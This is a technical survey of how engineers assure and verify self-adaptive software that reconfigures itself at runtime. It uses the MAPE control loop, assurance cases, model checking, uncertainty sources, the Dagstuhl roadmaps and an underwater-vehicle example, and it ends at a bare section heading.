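# Assurance and verification of software that reconfigures itself at runtime

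## Self-adaptive software and what it means to assure it

Self-adaptive software monitors itself and its surroundings while it runs, and changes its own configuration in response. A configuration is a particular choice of components, connections and parameter values, such as which servers are running, which supplier handles a payment, or how fast a robot moves. For example, when a shopping site gets busy, its cloud platform starts extra copies of the overloaded services, then shuts them down when traffic falls. This practice is called autoscaling, and *Decoupling Adaptive Control in TeaStore* (2025) cites it as a well-known case of self-adaptation.

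Assuring a system means providing evidence that it meets its requirements. Engineers traditionally gather most of that evidence before release. But self-adaptive software may be running a different configuration a week later from the one they examined, so researchers have developed methods that produce part of the evidence during operation. Some monitor the running system for violations, some recompute predictions from live data, and some keep a verified configuration to fall back on when nothing better is available.

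### The managed system and the controller

Much of the field's vocabulary goes back to IBM. In October 2001 the company published a manifesto warning that software had grown too complex for people to install, configure and tune by hand. *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (Kephart and Chess, 2003) set out IBM's remedy, in which administrators would state goals and the system would work out the settings that achieve them. The term "autonomic" alludes to the autonomic nervous system, which regulates the heartbeat without conscious attention. Kephart and Chess already expected trouble with assurance. They thought it virtually impossible to build a test system as large and complex as a realistic deployment, and suggested trying out a new component in service alongside an established one with a similar function.

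There is still no agreed definition of self-adaptation. Weyns (2020), in the textbook *An Introduction to Self-Adaptive Systems*, works with two principles. The external principle describes what an observer sees: the system copes with change and uncertainty with little or no human help. The internal principle concerns construction. A self-adaptive system has two distinct parts, a managed system that does the work users want and a controller that decides on and carries out changes to the managed system. (Other authors call the controller the managing system, the autonomic manager or the adaptation engine.)

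Weyns illustrates the split with a remote health service. The managed system takes readings from patients, sends them to a medical service for analysis and, depending on the result, changes a prescription or raises an alarm. Several outside companies offer each of these services, with different prices and failure rates. The controller only chooses among these providers. It tracks each provider's failure rate and price, and switches providers to keep the average failure rate below a threshold at the lowest cost.

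By the internal principle, a program that merely catches an error and tries again is not self-adaptive, because its error-handling code is mixed in with the code that does its main work. This distinction matters a good deal for assurance, because engineers can examine the controller separately if it is a separate piece of software. Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues (2017) do this in *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases*, where they assume that the managed system and its requirements are already correct and concentrate on the controller and its choices. The assumption is important because even a flawless controller is of little use if the managed system mishandles its commands.

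The managed system therefore needs sensors (in software, often just counters and logs) through which the controller can observe it, and effectors through which the controller can change it. It also needs a way to change safely while it is running. The classic solution is to wait until the affected part is quiescent, meaning that nothing is going on in it. In the health service, the controller may replace a provider only once that provider has no patient requests in progress.

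### One pass through the MAPE loop

Most controllers run a MAPE loop, which repeats four steps: monitoring, analysing, planning and executing. *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026) uses a drone on a mission as an example. The controller monitors the drone and its environment by collecting data, including the battery level. It analyses the data to determine whether a change is needed, and finds that the battery is running low and the drone could crash. It then plans to abandon the mission and land safely, and executes the plan by sending the drone the necessary commands.

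The four steps share a store of knowledge, typically models of the managed system and its environment, which is why many authors write MAPE-K. The controller usually has to evaluate configurations it has not tried. It cannot measure how the drone would behave in them, so it uses the models to make predictions, whose accuracy depends on that of the models.

Depending on the design, the loop may start at fixed intervals or when a sensor signals a change. Some controllers wait until the system has missed a goal, while others act on signs that it is about to miss one. People can also take part, for instance by approving a reconfiguration before it takes effect. The loop usually sits on top of faster, simpler control. For example, a MAPE controller may choose a vehicle's speed while the vehicle's built-in electronics maintain it.

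*State of the Art on Self-adaptive Systems* (Mahdavi Hezavehi, 2025) cites a large 2023 survey as evidence that industry widely applies these principles.

### Evidence, verification and the assurance case

*Perpetual Assurances for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Weyns, Bencomo and colleagues, 2019) defines assurance for these systems as providing evidence that they comply with their requirements. Engineers can produce this evidence offline and supplement it online, while the system runs. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) defines assurance as whatever justifies confidence in a claim. A claim is a true-or-false statement that some property stays within given limits, such as "The sensors use at most 120 joules per 10 metres". The two definitions are compatible, but the second highlights that relevant evidence can still be too weak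 to justify much confidence.

Evidence can come from tests, simulations, operating records, expert review or verification, which means checking a system, or a model of it, against a precise statement of what it should do. Engineers also need to explain why this evidence justifies trusting the system. They do this with an assurance case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system meets stated claims in a stated environment. When the claims are about safety, engineers usually call it a safety case. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), which defines a widely used way of drawing such arguments as diagrams, describes the argument as a connected series of claims that together establish an overall claim.

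Calinescu and colleagues give a small example, heating system software, in which the top claim is that the software is safe at all times. Three smaller claims support it: the control function is safe (supported by simulation), the monitoring function is safe (supported by testing), and the two are independent (supported by a formal proof). The independence claim is easy to overlook, but if the functions were not independent, a single fault could disable both the control function and the monitor that should detect it.

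An assurance case is always specific to an application and an environment. For self-adaptive software, it is also specific to a configuration, and the controller changes that configuration.

### State models, temporal properties and Markov chains

Many methods for assuring self-adaptive systems rely on a few ideas from formal verification, the branch of computer science concerned with checking designs mathematically.

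A state model lists the situations a system can be in, called states, and the steps between them, called transitions. A very simple model of a controller has four states: waiting, analysing, planning and executing. The controller can move from waiting to analysing, and from there to planning or, if nothing needs to change, back to waiting. Planning leads to executing, which leads back to waiting.

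A temporal property is a statement about how states follow one another over time. Some temporal properties rule something out for good, such as "the controller never gets stuck". Others require that something happens sooner or later, such as "whenever the controller has made a plan, it eventually carries the plan out". Engineers write these properties in a temporal logic, so that a program can read them. In the logic that Calinescu and colleagues use for their controllers, the second property looks roughly like this:

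A□ (PlanCreated → A◊ PlanExecuted)

The letter A means "on every possible path", the square means "always" and the diamond means "eventually".

Model checking automatically checks whether every behaviour of a state model satisfies such a property. Suppose the controller above needs the result of a calculation to finish analysing, and the engineer wants it always to return eventually to the waiting state. A model checker would find the path on which the result never arrives and the controller stays in the analysing state forever. A tester might miss that path because it appears only when the calculation hangs. The engineer could then add a time limit and run the check again. Model checking examines only the model, so its result may not apply to the real program if the two differ in some way that matters.

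A Markov chain is a state model with a probability on each transition, in which the next step depends only on the present state. For example, if each measurement a sensor takes is accurate with probability 0.9 and inaccurate with probability 0.1, the chance that two in a row are accurate is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. In a continuous-time Markov chain, the transitions also have rates, so the model covers how long things take. If the sensor takes 4 measurements per second on average, it yields an average of 3.6 accurate ones per second. Markov chains can be used to calculate how likely something is or how much of it to expect, whereas an ordinary state model only shows whether it can happen. Because the chain ignores anything before the present state, modelling a real sensor whose errors come in bursts would require extra states to record whether it is in the middle of a burst.

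### The running example: an underwater vehicle

Calinescu and colleagues tested their approach on an unmanned underwater vehicle, which they built as a simulation. The vehicle gathers data about the ocean, such as salinity or temperature, and cannot stay in contact with its operators during a mission, so it has to deal with failing sensors by itself. It carries three sensors that can all measure the same thing, at different speeds and different energy costs:

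| Sensor | Measurements per second at the start | Joules per measurement | Joules to switch on | Joules to switch off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3.0 | 10 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.4 | 8 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 2.1 | 5 | 1.0 |

The controller can switch each sensor on or off and change the vehicle's speed, so a configuration is a set of active sensors and a speed. Calinescu and colleagues considered 21 speeds between 1 and 5 metres per second for each of the seven ways to have at least one sensor on, which makes 147 configurations. Speed affects how likely each sensor is to measure accurately enough for the mission.

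The vehicle has four requirements:

- R1 (throughput): it takes at least 20 sufficiently accurate measurements for every 10 metres it travels.
- R2 (energy): its sensors use at most 120 joules per 10 metres.
- R3 (cost): if several configurations satisfy R1 and R2, it uses one with the lowest cost.
- R4 (safety): if the controller has not found a configuration that meets R1 to R3 within 2 seconds of a change in a sensor's rate, it reduces the speed to zero.

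Slowing the vehicle makes R1 easier to meet but R2 harder. At 2.5 metres per second, the vehicle covers 10 metres in 4 seconds. Sensors 2 and 3 together take 32 measurements in that time, using 72 joules, and R1 holds if at least 20 of the measurements are accurate. At 1 metre per second, the same sensors would take 80 measurements over the same distance but use 180 joules, which would violate R2.

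The cost in R3 is w₁E + w₂/v, where E is the energy that the sensors use over 10 metres, v is the speed, and the weights w₁ and w₂ reflect how much the operators value saving battery and finishing early. In one of their scenarios, Calinescu and colleagues set w₁ to 1 and w₂ to 200. With those weights, slowing from 4 to 2 metres per second adds as much to the cost as using 50 extra joules, not counting the extra energy needed at the slower speed.

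R4 limits how far the vehicle can travel without suitable measurements. At 5 metres per second, it travels 10 metres in 2 seconds. It then stays at zero speed until its sensors recover or an operator sends new instructions. Zero speed is the fallback configuration, used when no other can be justified.

Engineers can verify R4 before launch because the controller must choose zero speed when the 2 seconds are up, whatever the sensors do at sea. This is a temporal property of the controller, and Calinescu and colleagues confirmed by model checking the controller's state model that it always goes on to plan for zero speed once the time has run out. How quickly the vehicle then stops depends on the managed system, which they assume works properly.

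R1, R2 and R3 can't be checked before launch, because they depend on the rates at which the sensors are actually measuring. If sensor 3 failed in the example above, sensor 2 alone would take 16 measurements in 10 metres, which is fewer than the required 20, however accurate they are. Before launch, engineers can write the Markov chain for each sensor with the rate left blank. They could also work out the best configuration for a long list of possible rates, but the controller can't tell which entry applies until it has readings from the sensors.

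## Why evidence gathered before deployment runs out

When engineers verify software before deployment, they show that a model of the software, in an environment they have assumed, satisfies a particular property. In *Self-Adaptive Software Needs Quantitative Verification at Runtime*, this relationship takes the form

S, D ⊨ R

The specification S describes what the software must do, the domain assumptions D describe how the environment behaves, and the requirements R describe what people want to happen in the world outside the software. The symbol ⊨ means that R follows logically from S and D together.

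The deduction that specification S and domain assumptions D together guarantee requirements R remains valid after deployment, but it counts as evidence about a system in service only while S matches the running software, D matches its surroundings and R matches what its users want. D is often unreliable from the start because, as *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2025) points out, design-time methods generally rely on historical data and expert knowledge.

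### How each premise fails

Suppose the underwater vehicle travels at 2.5 metres per second with sensors 2 and 3 on, and 80% of their measurements are accurate enough. S is then the speed and the choice of sensors, D is the sensors' rates and accuracy, and R is the threshold of 20 accurate measurements per 10 metres. A change to any of them can undo the result:

| Situation | Measurements per 10 metres | Accurate ones, on average | Required |
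|---|---|---|---|
| As verified | 32 | 25.6 | 20 |
| S changes: the controller raises the speed to 4 metres per second | 20 | 16 | 20 |
| D changes: sensor 3 slows from 4 to 2 measurements per second | 24 | 19.2 | 20 |
| R changes: the scientists want more data | 32 | 25.6 | 30 |

The original calculation is still correct in every row, but it no longer applies. That doesn't always mean the system is failing. If sensor 3 sped up to 5 measurements per second, the old figures would be just as out of date, but the vehicle would collect more accurate measurements than before. Once the evidence is out of date, engineers may not find out until later whether the property still holds.

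Ordinary software faces the same changes. Its developers traditionally take it offline, modify it, retest it and redeploy it, and in regulated industries they may have to seek approval again. A self-adaptive system responds to a change in D while running, normally by changing S, so a single event can remove two premises. When sensor 3 slows down, the evidence about the old configuration no longer applies, and the controller moves to a new configuration for which there may be no evidence. *User-Guided Evolution* (2026) makes the stronger claim that every adaptation introduces uncertainty, even one that stays within permitted boundaries.

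### Location, level and nature

Weyns and colleagues classify uncertainty along three dimensions. One is location, the part of the model that the uncertainty affects: its input parameters, its structure or the system's operating context. For the vehicle, a sensor's rate is an input parameter, while the assumption that the sensors fail independently is part of the model's structure.

The level of uncertainty runs from 0, complete and deterministic knowledge, to 3, total ignorance. At level 1, engineers know that they don't know something, so they can leave a blank in the model for the missing value. They can't do this at level 2 because they are unaware that anything is missing.

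The nature of an uncertainty is epistemic if it comes from a lack of knowledge, and aleatory if the thing itself varies. Engineers may not know sensor 3's average rate at a new depth, but they can learn it from some readings at that depth. Whether the next measurement will be accurate is partly chance, and more data improves their estimate of the odds without revealing the outcome. Observation can reduce epistemic uncertainty, perhaps enough to restore a lapsed result, but a claim about something aleatory has to be a probability, an average or a worst case.

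### Where the uncertainty comes from

Weyns and colleagues list fifteen sources of uncertainty, and five of them do particular damage to evidence gathered in advance.

One reason is model drift, the growing mismatch between a system and the model used to reason about it. In *Uncertainty in Self-Adaptive Software Systems*, Esfahani and Malek describe a search-and-rescue robot whose controller orders a switch from TCP to UDP, two protocols for sending data over a network. If the switch fails and the controller doesn't detect the failure, its model will still show the robot using UDP. Esfahani and Malek distinguish drift, which develops over time, from simplifying assumptions that make a model imprecise from the start, such as ignoring the difference in delay between TCP and UDP. A successful adaptation also causes drift unless something updates the model.

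Incompleteness means that a part of the system or its model is knowingly missing. For example, some software looks up the services it needs while it runs, so nobody can examine those services beforehand. Engineers then have to work out which parts of the assurance to postpone. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes marking the postponed claims as deferred in the assurance case, so that software tools can find those that still lack evidence.

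Automatic learning creates uncertainty because a program that learns from limited data may behave in ways its developers didn't expect. Weyns and colleagues call this uncertainty epistemic for the application, which has only imperfect data to learn from, but aleatory for the user, who sees a statistical process add randomness to the results. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) argue that even a formally verified property of a model gives practical assurance only when engineers connect it to the requirements of the whole system and to assumptions about its environment.

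Goals can also change, because of new customer needs, regulations or market conditions. In *Modeling Dimensions of Self-Adaptive Software Systems*, Andersson, de Lemos and colleagues describe a program that collects share prices from several websites. If some of the sites start to charge, its owners may want it to look for free ones, a goal it never had before. A new goal usually reaches the system only when a person enters it, so better sensors wouldn't help.

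Finally, many systems include parts that belong to someone else, who may change them without notice. *Self-Adaptive Software Needs Quantitative Verification at Runtime* analyses a medical-assistance system much like the remote health service described earlier. The probability that a request for analysis leads to a failed alarm is

P = (1 − y) × 0.12 × x

where y is the failure rate of the analysis service, x is the failure rate of the alarm service, and 0.12 is the share of successful analyses that call for an alarm. Suppose the limit for P is 0.1%, y is 2% and x is 0.5%. Then P is about 0.06%, which is acceptable. If the alarm company makes a change that doubles its failure rate, P rises to about 0.12% and breaks the limit, even though the operators of the medical system have changed nothing.

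Researchers have paid more attention to some of these sources than to others. For *Uncertainty in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2021), Hezavehi, Weyns and colleagues surveyed 54 researchers about their current practice. Only seven linked a source of uncertainty to a method for handling it, and in nearly every case that source was the environment. Hezavehi and colleagues concluded that methods for environmental uncertainty were fairly well established, but they could not identify an established practice for the other sources.

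### Counting the configurations

An obvious reply is that engineers could verify every configuration before release and let the controller choose only among those.

A system of ten components, each either on or off, has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 configurations. A computer that checks one per second would finish in about 17 minutes.

But a system can also fail while switching between configurations, for example if it turns off a sensor before the replacement delivers data. Cheng, Eder and colleagues (2015) say in *Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self-Adaptive Systems* that the required properties must hold before, during and after an adaptation. The system can switch from each of the 1,024 configurations to any of the other 1,023, which gives 1,047,552 switches, or about 12 days of checking at one second each. Both directions need checking because switching from A to B can fail in ways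 that switching from B to A cannot.

These figures leave out the environment. Including five yes-or-no facts about it, such as whether the network is up, would multiply the number of checks by 32, to about 33.5 million, which would take more than a year instead of 12 days. With 20 components instead of ten, there would be about 1.1 trillion switches even without the environment, and checking them would take about 35,000 years.

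These figures are upper limits, since many combinations may be illegal and the controller may never make most of the switches. Checking each component separately would take much less work, but Cheng and colleagues warn that properties of the parts typically don't carry over to the whole, because the parts depend on one another. They see more promise in the fact that many of the unknowns are already settled once a system is running. The system is then in one configuration, so it can make only 1,023 switches, or ten if it changes one component at a time.

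### When verification in advance is enough

The count is based on checking each case separately, but engineers can sometimes avoid this. Cordy, Classen and colleagues (2013), in *Model checking adaptive software with featured transition systems*, put all the configurations into a single state model. Each transition has a condition that determines which configurations can take it, so the model checker can analyse behaviour that many configurations share without restarting for each one. The model also represents changes in the environment as further on-off conditions.

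One example is a program that forwards messages and can switch encryption on or off, in a network that is sometimes safe and sometimes not. The program cannot reconfigure itself between choosing a route and sending the message, so if it chooses a route in an unsafe network while encryption is off, it will send the message unencrypted. Checking the two configurations separately could miss whether the program switches encryption on in time.

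This handles the number of variations well, at least when they share most of their behaviour, but it still depends on D. Engineers have to list every relevant environmental condition beforehand, and the program must be able to detect each one. Cordy and colleagues also assume that reconfiguration is instantaneous, which excludes failures halfway through a switch.

Engineers can do without most of D if the property concerns only the controller. *From Model-Based Design to Formal Verification of Adaptive Embedded Systems* (Adler, Schaefer and colleagues, 2007) describes a building with modules that detect people, control the light, run the lamp and raise an alarm. If the camera fails, the detection module switches to a motion sensor. The module's output is then of lower quality, which may cause other modules to adapt, and their changes may trigger more. Adler and colleagues verify before deployment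 that such a chain settles within a bounded number of steps, which they can do because their model separates the rules for adapting from the work the modules do. The vehicle's requirement R4, to choose zero speed when time runs out, also concerns only the controller.

Another option is to build in a margin, so that the property holds across a range of conditions. Suppose the vehicle runs all three sensors at 3 metres per second, still with 80% accuracy. It collects about 35 accurate measurements per 10 metres and uses 110 joules. If any one sensor fails completely, it still collects at least 21, so this configuration satisfies R1 and R2 through any single sensor failure without a new check. However, sensors 2 and 3 alone would meet R1 at that speed for 60 joules, so running all three gives up R3, the requirement to minimise cost. The margin also doesn't cover the failure of both sensors 2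 and 3, because sensor 1 takes fewer than 17 measurements, which is too few for R1 even if they are all accurate.

Robust control, a branch of control engineering, makes such margins systematic by designing a controller to work for every disturbance within stated bounds. Hezavehi and colleagues describe a related method for software, SimCA*, which handles noise, changing system parameters and changes in quality requirements, if engineers have defined the changes in requirements beforehand. The bounds are hard to choose well. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026), about AI that manages communication networks, notes that excessive restrictions limit the benefits of autonomy, while insufficient ones expose the network to unacceptable risks.

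If a property holds in every configuration, it doesn't matter which one the controller picks. The vehicle has one such property, since no configuration exceeds 5 metres per second. R1 doesn't hold in every configuration, because sensor 2 alone at top speed takes only 8 measurements in 10 metres. The requirements that lead people to build a self-adaptive system tend to be like R1, because there would be little reason to adapt if every configuration satisfied them.

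Verification in advance therefore works best for a small, closed set of configurations and conditions, for properties that hold by a wide margin, and for the controller's own logic. The vehicle has few enough configurations, but its sensor rates are known only once it is at sea. Few researchers would give up either advance verification or runtime evidence. Respondents to a survey by Hezavehi and colleagues agreed that engineers should address uncertainty both at design time and at runtime, and Cheng and colleagues expect a substantial part of the work to remain in development, even for highly dynamic systems.

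### Anticipated and unanticipated change

Runtime evidence also has limits, which depend on whether engineers anticipated the change. A change is anticipated if they know its form in advance but not its values. Sensor 3 slowing down is an anticipated change because the model already contains a rate for that sensor, and the controller only has to fill in the new number. A change is unanticipated if no model of it exists.

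Solano, Caldas and colleagues (2019), in *Taming Uncertainty in the Assurance Process of Self-Adaptive Systems*, study a network of sensors that monitors a patient's vital signs. For the known sensors, they derive formulas before deployment with reliability and cost as parameters, and the controller supplies the values during operation. They also include a placeholder for a data-collection task that nobody can specify in advance, but they leave handling it to future work.

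Andersson and colleagues use a finer scale for how far a change was anticipated. In their example of a program that supplies share prices, the failure of a website is foreseen, and the program handles it alone. An upgrade to the web server software is foreseeable, and people will probably have to help. A demand for weather forecasts instead of share prices is unforeseen.

Researchers disagree about whether self-adaptive systems can cope with unanticipated change at all. In the second part of their survey, Hezavehi and colleagues asked 51 researchers, and 36 (71%) thought that such systems could deal with at least some of it. The other 15 doubted this mainly because a system cannot monitor a change that nobody anticipated and cannot handle a type of change that nobody built it for. But some of the 36 argued only that self-adaptive systems should have this ability in principle, and others thought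 that systems could cope only if the change stayed within certain limits or the system could learn about it.

Suppose a fishing net catches on the vehicle and halves its speed from 2.5 to 1.25 metres per second, but the controller still calculates with the speed it ordered. Sensors 2 and 3 now use 144 joules per 10 metres, which violates R2, but the controller calculates 72. R4's fallback to zero speed isn't triggered, because it applies only after a change in a sensor's rate, and the rates are normal.

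Some of the majority would reply that detecting an unexpected symptom counts as awareness. If the controller compared the distance travelled with its predictions, it could detect that something was wrong without any information about the net. But it would still have no model of a vehicle dragging a net, and so no sound basis for choosing among the other 146 configurations.

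## What the Dagstuhl seminars asked of assurance

Researchers developed much of the argument for runtime evidence at Schloss Dagstuhl, a centre in Germany that hosts small, invitation-only seminars on computer science. It held three seminars on self-adaptive systems, in January 2008, October 2010 and December 2013. After each one, participants wrote a roadmap, a joint paper that reviews the field and lists problems for researchers to work on next.

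### From a supplement to a lifelong process

Assurance was one of four themes at the 2008 seminar, along with modelling, requirements and engineering. According to the first roadmap, engineers already checked requirements and designs during development but needed ways to supplement those checks at runtime.

The 2010 seminar also had four themes: design choices, development processes, decentralised control, and practical runtime verification and validation (de Lemos, Giese and colleagues, 2013, in *Software Engineering for Self-Adaptive Systems*). The last was a narrower heading for assurance. Validation means checking that a system does what its users need. One challenge was to find incremental methods, which build on earlier results instead of starting again after every change.

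The third seminar was entirely about assurance and had 43 participants. According to its announcement, Schloss Dagstuhl's *Software Engineering for Self-Adaptive Systems*, the first two had shown that the classical steps of software development were too limited a framework for discussing assurance, because the boundary between development and operation often doesn't apply to self-adaptive systems. The organisers asked whether evidence could express a level of confidence instead of correctness, and what should happen if runtime verification itself fails. They also asked whether society would accept the added risks of self-adaptive software in return for its benefits.

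In the third roadmap, *Software Engineering for Self-adaptive Systems*, de Lemos, Garlan and colleagues organised their response into three strands: perpetual assurance, ways to compose and decompose assurances, and lessons from control theory. In perpetual assurance, people and the system together keep producing evidence throughout the system's life. Weyns and colleagues, who developed the idea at length, say that offline evidence with an online complement is not enough. This goes well beyond the 2008 position. Some systems leave little room for the human part. The underwater vehicle, for example, has no contact with its operators during a mission, so people can contribute only between missions.

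### Ten requirements for perpetual assurance

Weyns and colleagues divide the evidence in two. Uncertainty barely affects some parts of a system and its environment, and engineers can assure those offline by traditional means, as they do for the vehicle's requirement R4. For the other parts, the evidence becomes available only at runtime, once the system has reduced or quantified the uncertainty. The ten requirements describe a process that can supply it:

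| Group | The process must | On the underwater vehicle, for example |
|---|---|---|
| Observe and quantify uncertainty | 1. Observe the sources of uncertainty | Record each sensor's rate |
| | 2. Quantify the uncertainty and, if possible, reduce it | Estimate the current rate from recent readings |
| | 3. Handle sources that overlap | Distinguish a slow sensor from an inaccurate one |
| Derive and integrate evidence | 4. Derive new evidence | Recalculate energy use for the new rates |
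| | 5. Integrate it into the assurance argument | Attach the result to the claim about energy |
| Combine human and machine work | 6. Combine automatic evidence with evidence from experts | Add an engineer's inspection after the mission |
| Assure the assurance tools | 7. Provide evidence for everything that carries out 1 to 6 | Certify the program that recalculates energy use |
| Be timely, light and auditable | 8. Update the argument in time | Finish before switching configuration |
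| | 9. Limit the overhead | Leave enough computing power for the mission |
| | 10. Let people audit the evidence and the argument | Keep a readable record in case of failure |

Overlapping uncertainty can mislead a controller even when all its data are correct. In the earlier example, when sensor 3 slowed down, the vehicle's accurate measurements fell from 25.6 to 19.2 per 10 metres. They would have fallen to the same figure if both sensors had kept their speed but their accuracy had dropped from 80% to 60%. A controller that counts only accurate measurements can't tell which change occurred, so it might switch off a healthy sensor.

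The seventh requirement exists because perpetual assurance adds tools and human tasks that an ordinary system doesn't have, and these can fail too. A model checker that produces evidence at runtime, for example, needs certification for that use. Calinescu and colleagues make part of this explicit by asking for separate evidence about the platform that runs the controller, the controller's functions and its decisions at runtime. Taken literally, the requirement leads to a regress, since evidence about a model checker also comes from tools and people, which would need evidence of their own. Engineers would have to stop somewhere, probably at tools with a long record of reliable use.

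Timeliness means updating the argument before the system does anything that the previous version didn't cover. A controller can do this when it initiates the change, by waiting for the new result before it switches configuration, but not when the environment changes first. Once sensor 3 has slowed down, the vehicle is already operating in conditions the old argument doesn't cover, and R4 only limits how long the controller may take to respond.

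In the third roadmap, de Lemos and colleagues call for more research to test whether the ten requirements are valid and complete. They also accept that some systems need much less assurance than others. Ordinary testing may be enough if the system also runs sanity checks, which are quick calculations of whether a condition still holds. For a more critical system, engineers could use model checking to establish a safe range of behaviour in advance and have the system check at runtime that its next step stays within that range.

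### Dividing the work over time and between parts

A process that meets all ten requirements could easily be too slow or use too much memory and computing power, especially as the system grows. Both the roadmap and the longer paper on perpetual assurance propose reducing this overhead by dividing the work, either over time or between parts of the system.

One way to divide it over time is to prepare offline and finish online. Before launch, engineers can work out that with sensors 2 and 3 on, the vehicle takes an average of

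N = 10 × (r₂p₂ + r₃p₃) / v

accurate measurements per 10 metres, where r is a sensor's rate, p is the share of its measurements that are accurate, and v is the speed. At sea, the controller only has to insert the current values and check that N is at least 20. Realistic models produce far longer formulas, but filling them in is still much cheaper than deriving them. The drawback is that a change in the system's structure may require a new formula. Weyns and colleagues therefore expect this technique to work best for systems with a fixed structure or few configurations.

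The other way is to accept an approximate answer and refine it if necessary. Statistical model checking, for example, estimates a probability by simulating many runs of the system. If the true probability is p, the standard error after n independent runs is √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.8, 100 runs give a standard error of 0.04, and 10,000 runs reduce it to 0.004. A controller that must decide quickly could use 100 runs if the requirement were a probability of at least 0.6, but not if it were 0.79. Changes in structure are less of a problem for this method because it doesn't need a complete list of the system's states.

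Space decomposition, as the roadmap calls it, means verifying each component separately and deriving the properties of the whole system from the results. For the ten on-off components counted earlier, that means checking 20 cases instead of 1,024 configurations, but, as Cheng and colleagues warned, the results may not carry over to the whole system.

Assume-guarantee reasoning addresses this by making the dependence between components explicit. Engineers might verify that a drone always lands before its battery runs out, assuming that its battery gauge is accurate to within 5%, and then verify the gauge separately. Some methods also reuse earlier results by using the way components are nested. Others recheck only the smallest set of components that a change affects.

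De Lemos and colleagues point out that assurance arguments can depend on one another too. A system may have one argument that it performs well and another that it protects itself against attack. Even if the two goals seem compatible, both arguments rely on the same monitoring and planning components, so engineers can't treat them as independent. The formula for the vehicle also contains a hidden dependence, since it adds the outputs of two sensors and assumes that switching one on doesn't affect the other.

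### Guarantees from control theory

Control engineers have long been able to guarantee how certain feedback loops behave. In such a loop, a controller compares a measured quantity with a target and adjusts a setting to reduce the error. With a mathematical model of the process, engineers can prove that the loop is stable, meaning that errors die out instead of growing. They can also calculate how quickly it settles, how far it overshoots and how close to the target it ends up.

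Suppose a website's response time is 80 milliseconds above target and each extra server reduces it by 10 milliseconds. A cautious controller adds one server for every 20 milliseconds of error, so it adds 4 servers, which halves the error to 40 milliseconds, and then 2 more, which halves it again. An aggressive controller adds one server for every 4 milliseconds of error, so it adds 20 servers and overshoots to 120 milliseconds below target, then removes 30 and ends up 180 milliseconds above.

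Each adjustment multiplies the error by 1 − ag, where a is the effect of one server in milliseconds and g is the number of servers the controller adds per millisecond of error. The loop is stable if ag is between 0 and 2. For the cautious controller ag is 0.5, and for the aggressive one it is 2.5. Robust control provides margins like that of the cautious controller, which would remain stable even if each server had almost four times the expected effect, because ag stays below 2 until a reaches 40.

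The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the model, which assumes that every server has the same effect and that the effect appears before the next adjustment. Real servers take time to start, and the tenth may help less than the first. Changing the setting must also be able to bring the system to its target, a property called controllability. If a slow database is causing the delay, adding web servers won't help.

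These guarantees could support claims about the adaptation itself. De Lemos and colleagues give the example of a system that adds web servers within two minutes after the load on each server exceeds a threshold, and brings the load back below the threshold within five minutes. Such a claim may hold only if demand rises and then stays constant.

When conditions vary too much for any single controller, adaptive control adds a second loop that can adjust or replace the first while the system runs. The system can then handle a wider range of conditions, but engineers need evidence about the second loop as well. De Lemos and colleagues acknowledge that no clear guidelines exist on when control theory applies directly to self-adaptive software. If nobody can build a reasonably precise model, they recommend using control theory's concepts to decide what questions to ask about a design. It is also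 an open question whether two loops that are each stable remain stable when they act on the same system.

### Evidence in research and trust in industry

Two reviews of work published before the third seminar show how little evidence researchers had been offering. One of them, *Claims and Supporting Evidence for Self-Adaptive Systems*, by Weyns, Iftikhar and colleagues, examined 96 of 124 papers from the SEAMS symposium between 2006 and 2011 and the book that followed the first Dagstuhl seminar. For evidence, 51% of the papers used simple or toy examples and the other 49% relied on discussion. None had industrial evidence, and 66% reported no limitations. Of the papers' claims about software quality, 88% were that self-adaptation improved it and only about 6% were that self-adaptation guaranteed it. The most common application was service-based software, at 34%, followed by robotics at 15%.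 SEAMS was a workshop until 2010, which may explain some of the weak evaluation, and the reviewers did not extend their conclusions to the whole field.

*A Survey of Formal Methods in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Weyns, Iftikhar and colleagues, 2012) reviews 75 papers that used formal methods for self-adaptation, selected from 6,353 published in 16 conferences and journals between 2000 and 2011. Most of the 75 used formal notation to reason about a design. Only 23 used model checking or proof to provide evidence that a property held. A third used formal methods at runtime. Embedded systems, such as robots and vehicle electronics, accounted for 46.7% of the applications, and service-based systems for 26.7%.

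A later literature review, *Self-Adaptive Systems* (2021), found more quantitative evaluation, though its figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. In one of its categories of research, 44% of evaluations were quantitative, 35% were case studies and 15% were comparisons. Measuring better performance in an experiment doesn't establish that a requirement will always hold.

Practitioners rely on different methods from those researchers emphasise. For *Self-Adaptation in Industry*, Weyns, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2022) invited 355 practitioners to complete a survey between November 2020 and July 2022. They received 184 valid responses, 100 of them from people who had worked with self-adaptive systems. They recruited through their own contacts, so that proportion is not a good estimate for industry as a whole. The most common kinds of adaptation were autoscaling (33 mentions)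 and automatic tuning (28).

Ninety-one people gave usable answers when asked how they made sure they could trust these systems, and they mentioned techniques 152 times. Extensive testing had 58 mentions, runtime monitoring and alerts 27, human supervision 22, benchmarking 10, and trusted third-party software 8. Verification had only three, and at least one of those referred to checks by people rather than formal methods. Most respondents also kept people involved in at least some adaptations. Of the 100 respondents, 19 said that most of their solutions were fully automated, 31 described them as semi-automated, and 47 as a mixture.

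This may be partly because mistakes often do little harm. One respondent used autoscaling from trusted vendors mainly for data analysis that wasn't critical to the business. Still, 52 of the 100 said they faced risks at least sometimes when engineering self-adaptive systems, and 25 of the 113 problems practitioners wanted researchers' help with concerned guarantees. One respondent warned that a sequence of automatic actions, each acceptable on its own, can cause an outage worse than the original fault. Another described testing each action in isolation before adding it to the system, which would not catch such a sequence.

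## Monitoring a running system against temporal logic

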